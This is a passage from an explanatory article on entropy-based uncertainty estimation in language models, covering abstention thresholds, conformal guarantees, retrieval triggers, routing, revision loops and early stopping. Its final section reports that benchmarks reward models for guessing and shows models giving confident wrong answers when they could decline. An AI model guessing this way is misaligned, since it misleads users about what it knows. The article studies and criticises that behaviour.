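A smooth curve avoids the jumps between groups. The curve p = 1/(1 + e^(8.3H − 3.3)), where H is the mean entropy, fits these figures well. It puts the 75 per cent threshold at 0.27 nats and the 90 per cent threshold at 0.13. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) fitted curves of this type for three models that reason about images, then tested them on different datasets. Entropy averaged over the whole response transferred better than entropy over the final answer alone. An engineer still has to refit the curve after post-training, which can change entropy without changing accuracy.

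Researchers often summarize a risk–coverage curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A large reduction in this area can still leave most answers wrong. In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model turned plain-language requests into commands for a network switch. Ranking requests by how much 30 sampled commands differed reduced the area by 26 per cent compared with random abstention. But without extra context only 20 per cent of the commands matched the reference exactly, so the average risk fell from 80 per cent to about 59 per cent. The ranking could help an operator decide which commands to check first, but it could not justify deploying them unchecked.

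### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose we have scores for 99 held-out questions and one new question. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100. If we set the cutoff at the 90th smallest held-out score, the new score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being at or below it. This guarantee holds even if the score is a poor measure of uncertainty.

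Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, apply the idea to token entropy.

1. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the program adds up the token entropies in each answer.
2. On held-out questions, the program collects the totals for right answers. For a risk level of 10 per cent, it sets the cutoff at about their 90th percentile.
3. For a new question, the program keeps every answer whose total is no higher than the cutoff.

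The intended guarantee is that the kept answers will include a right one for at least 90 per cent of questions. It does not limit the error rate among the kept answers, because nine answers with only one right still count as a success. Xu and Lu also exclude questions for which none of the ten answers is right. Abstention matters most for these questions, and a deployed system can't identify them without knowing the answer.

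Pooling the right answers from all the held-out questions weakens the guarantee further. Suppose half the questions have ten right answers with low entropy, and the other half have one right answer with high entropy. About 91 per cent of the right answers have low entropy, so the cutoff falls among them. The program would discard the only right answer to half the questions, although the nominal limit is 10 per cent. Setting the cutoff from one score per question, the lowest entropy among its right answers, would fix this.

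In the experiments, coverage at the 10 per cent level was between 94 and 100 per cent for six models on two sets of questions. But the program kept about nine of the ten answers in every case, and about five of ten at the 50 per cent level. The cutoffs were meant to keep 90 and 50 per cent of the right answers, and they kept about the same shares of all answers. That could happen if entropy hardly distinguished right from wrong answers, if nearly all the answers were right, or if the cutoffs were calculated from all answers, which Xu and Lu allow. In any case, the results give little reason to think entropy helped remove wrong answers.

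Exchangeability can fail too, for instance if users start asking about topics that were rare among the held-out questions. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average, so coverage could be 90 per cent overall but only 50 per cent for questions about birth years.

A direct estimate of the error rate is more useful for deciding when to abstain. In the invented results, 38 of the 300 answers below 0.3 nats are wrong. If the engineer chose that cutoff before seeing these results, the true error rate is below about 16 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound also assumes that future questions will resemble the held-out ones.

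### Matching the response to the cause of doubt

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention when uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieval or further training when it is epistemic. This distinction is too coarse for choosing a response. If a user asks for any UK city, the uncertainty over which one to name is aleatoric, but the model should name one rather than abstain. Uncertainty from an ambiguous request is also aleatoric, and there the model should ask the user what they meant.

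| Situation | Best response | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, several wordings | Answer | High token entropy but low semantic entropy |
| Several acceptable answers | Pick one | A request for any example, such as "name a city" |
| Ambiguous request | Ask the user | Answers agree once the request has one meaning |
| Missing knowledge | Look it up or decline | Answers still differ when only one can be right |
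| Confident mistake | Check an outside source | No signal from this model's token probabilities |

Testing whether a request is ambiguous requires rewriting it. Suppose "Who won the championship in 2024?" is equally likely to refer to either of two competitions, and the model knows both winners. The entropy over answers is 0.69 nats, but it falls to zero when the request names the competition. For the organist's birth year, with four equally likely answers, the entropy stays at 1.39 nats however precisely the request identifies the organist.

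Entropy over the four cities would also stay at 1.39 nats, so this test can't distinguish the request about the city from the one about the organist. A program has to tell them apart by their wording, which is "a city" in one case and "the year" in the other.

Token entropy can also help locate the unclear part of a request. Alsamarneh and Alhussein wrote or selected 198 requests with different amounts of missing or unclear information. One was to watch traffic on "the port serving our core switch uplink", without identifying the port. Others included every value but described the task vaguely. They divided the words in each generated command into keywords, which belong to the switch's fixed syntax, and parameters, such as port numbers and user names. They scored each word by its most uncertain token and averaged the scores for each type.

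Parameter entropy rose with the number of missing values. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54 in most settings, and 0.85 when the prompt included a template of the command. Keyword entropy rose as the description became vaguer, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.54. A system could therefore ask for a missing value when entropy is high on a parameter, and ask the user to rephrase the task when it is high on a keyword.

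The study tested each type of entropy only against its matching type of ambiguity. Parameter entropy might also rise when the description is vague, which would make it less useful for choosing a question. Commands also suit the method unusually well, because a program can look up which words are keywords, whereas ordinary prose has no such list.

### Searching, handing over and revising

A system can also use entropy to decide when to fetch documents. A program monitors entropy as the model drafts a sentence. If entropy rises above a cutoff, the program searches with the question and the uncertain part of the draft, adds the results to the prompt and has the model rewrite the sentence. The system can then use the new draft's entropy to help decide whether to answer, although a false document can lower entropy as much as a true one.

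An entropy trigger for searches has to be selective. In the reasoning that Wang and colleagues analysed, a fifth of tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats. A cutoff at that level would trigger about 100 searches in a 500-token response with the same distribution. Applying the cutoff only to names, dates and numbers, and allowing one search per sentence, would avoid most of them. Each retrieved document also adds computation, because the model has to process it.

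An entropy threshold can also decide which questions to send to a larger model. In the invented results, the small model could answer the 300 questions below 0.3 nats and send the other 200 to the larger one. If the larger model gets 80 per cent of those right, total accuracy rises from 72 to 84 per cent. If it costs ten times as much per question, the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 times that of the small model, or half the cost of using the larger model for every question. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the larger model's answers to the 200 questions add 40 points before the extra cost is counted, while abstaining on them adds zero.

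The 80 per cent must be the larger model's accuracy on the questions the small model forwards to it. These will often be hard for both models, so the larger model's accuracy on a whole benchmark would overstate the benefit. If the small model forwards requests to name a UK city, the system spends compute on a second answer that is no better than the first.

Asking the same model to revise its answer once costs less. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, trigger a revision if any of three conditions holds:

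- perplexity exceeds 1.4, which corresponds to an average surprisal of 0.34 nats
- the entropy of any token exceeds 1.5 nats, computed from the most likely alternatives
- at least three tokens have a probability below 0.5

The model then receives its first answer with a list of the uncertain tokens, their alternatives and the surrounding words. OpenAI's 4.1-mini revised 31 per cent of its responses after this step. Human ratings of quality rose from 78.3 to 94.7 per cent of a reasoning model's level, at about a third of its cost. Without the entropy condition, the model revised 18 per cent of responses and quality was 87.3 per cent of the reasoning model's level. Leaving the alternatives out of the list lowered quality by 4.9 points.

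These results are weak evidence for general use. Correa and de Matos work for a company that develops such systems, and the ratings come from a curated set of technical and open-ended questions. The third condition also does not adjust for response length, so most long responses would probably trigger a revision. Listing the alternatives may help the model notice a slip, but a list of four possible birth years gives it no new information about the organist.

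### Ending reasoning early

Systems that sample many responses can save computation by stopping the weak ones early. Fu and colleagues' DeepConf first generates 16 complete responses to each question and scores each by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens, using the truncated version of self-certainty. It then sets a confidence cutoff that the top tenth of these responses would pass in the stricter setting, or the top nine-tenths in the looser one. DeepConf stops any new response as soon as its confidence falls below the cutoff, and it starts no more responses once a single answer has a large enough share of the confidence-weighted vote.

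DeepConf used up to 84.7 per cent fewer tokens than generating 512 full responses. But confident responses can share a mistake, and keeping only the most confident tenth lowered accuracy in some tests.

The cutoff is useful for comparing attempts at one question but not for deciding whether to answer it. If all 16 initial responses are wrong, the most confident of them still set the cutoff for the rest. The leading answer's share of the vote is more relevant to abstention, although it can also be high when many responses make the same mistake.

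A single response may also continue long after the model has found the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, studied a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. They found clusters of high-entropy tokens, often at words such as "wait" and "check", and cut the reasoning at one of these clusters before asking the model for its answer. Cutting at the last cluster saved 26.8 per cent of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Cutting at the fourth from last saved 67.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

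This shows that much of the late reasoning was unnecessary, but it does not provide a stopping rule. The researchers chose the cuts after the reasoning was complete, and a program can't identify the last cluster during generation. High entropy at "wait" could mark the start of a needless check or the discovery of a mistake. A program could instead probe for the answer at each cluster and stop when the answer no longer changes. At about 20 forward passes per probe, ten probes would add about 2 per cent to the passes needed for a 10,000-token response.

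Jiang and colleagues train the model to stop sooner. They sample several responses to each problem and find the shortest correct one. In longer correct responses, they penalize high-entropy tokens that come after that length. On four sets of mathematics problems, this cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6,467 to 3,048 tokens and raised accuracy from 64.9 to 68.7 per cent. Any entropy cutoff chosen before this training would need to be rechecked, because the training acts directly on high-entropy tokens.

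### Confidence that no longer depends on the image

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can make confident mistakes that text probabilities do not reveal. Raghu and Pandev tested three such models, with 2 to about 9 billion parameters, on 900 questions. Annotators marked the part of each image needed for the answer. Attention to that part fell by more than half on average between the first reasoning token and the last answer token for every model and dataset, and by about 90 per cent in some combinations.

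A model's confidence could stay high even when it gave little attention to the image. One model answered two nearly identical questions about maps, one of which the test's creators had altered. It answered the original correctly with 90.2 per cent confidence and the altered one incorrectly with 87.2 per cent. On the altered question, its attention to the image collapsed during the reasoning, and its answer followed what it had learned about the usual map.

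The image's share of attention tends to shrink as the text grows. This is not always a problem, since a model that has already extracted the numbers from a diagram may no longer need the image. For two of the models, confident answers with little attention to the image were more often wrong on expert-level science questions, but not on mathematics.

Raghu and Pandev therefore tested an extra check. The system first abstained on the 10 per cent of questions with the highest entropy-based risk. It then rejected the 5 per cent of remaining answers with the least attention to the image, and relaxed the entropy cutoff to bring coverage back to 90 per cent. This reduced risk in 6 of 18 tests on new datasets and increased it in 12, with changes ranging from a 1.9-point reduction on science questions to a 1.9-point increase on mathematics. Using such a check requires knowing whether the task needs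 continued use of the image, and Raghu and Pandev supplied that information themselves.

### Why models guess

All these methods have to work on models that may have learned to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", c is zero and so is the threshold. Even a random guess at a birthday then has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

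Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while another gives the same 70 correct answers and guesses on the other 30, getting three right. If only correct answers count, the second model scores 73 and the first scores 70. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the second scores 73 − 81 = −8, while the first still scores 70. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

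One proposal is to add penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Researchers could then check whether a model declines more often as the threshold rises. The argument for this proposal is based on what the scoring rewards and does not include a test of how much the change would reduce guessing. An operator can also withhold high-entropy answers, but this only works if the model's token probabilities are more spread out when it guesses.

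Leading models vary widely in their tendency to guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent.

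Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but its net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers, was 46. So it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. The table shows what the two models would score under different penalties for wrong answers if their responses stayed the same.

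| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 does better only if the penalty is below about half a point. It might decline more often if the instructions stated a higher penalty.

The hallucination rate differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong, which by the same estimates is about 7 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and at least 22 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. A low hallucination rate also doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.
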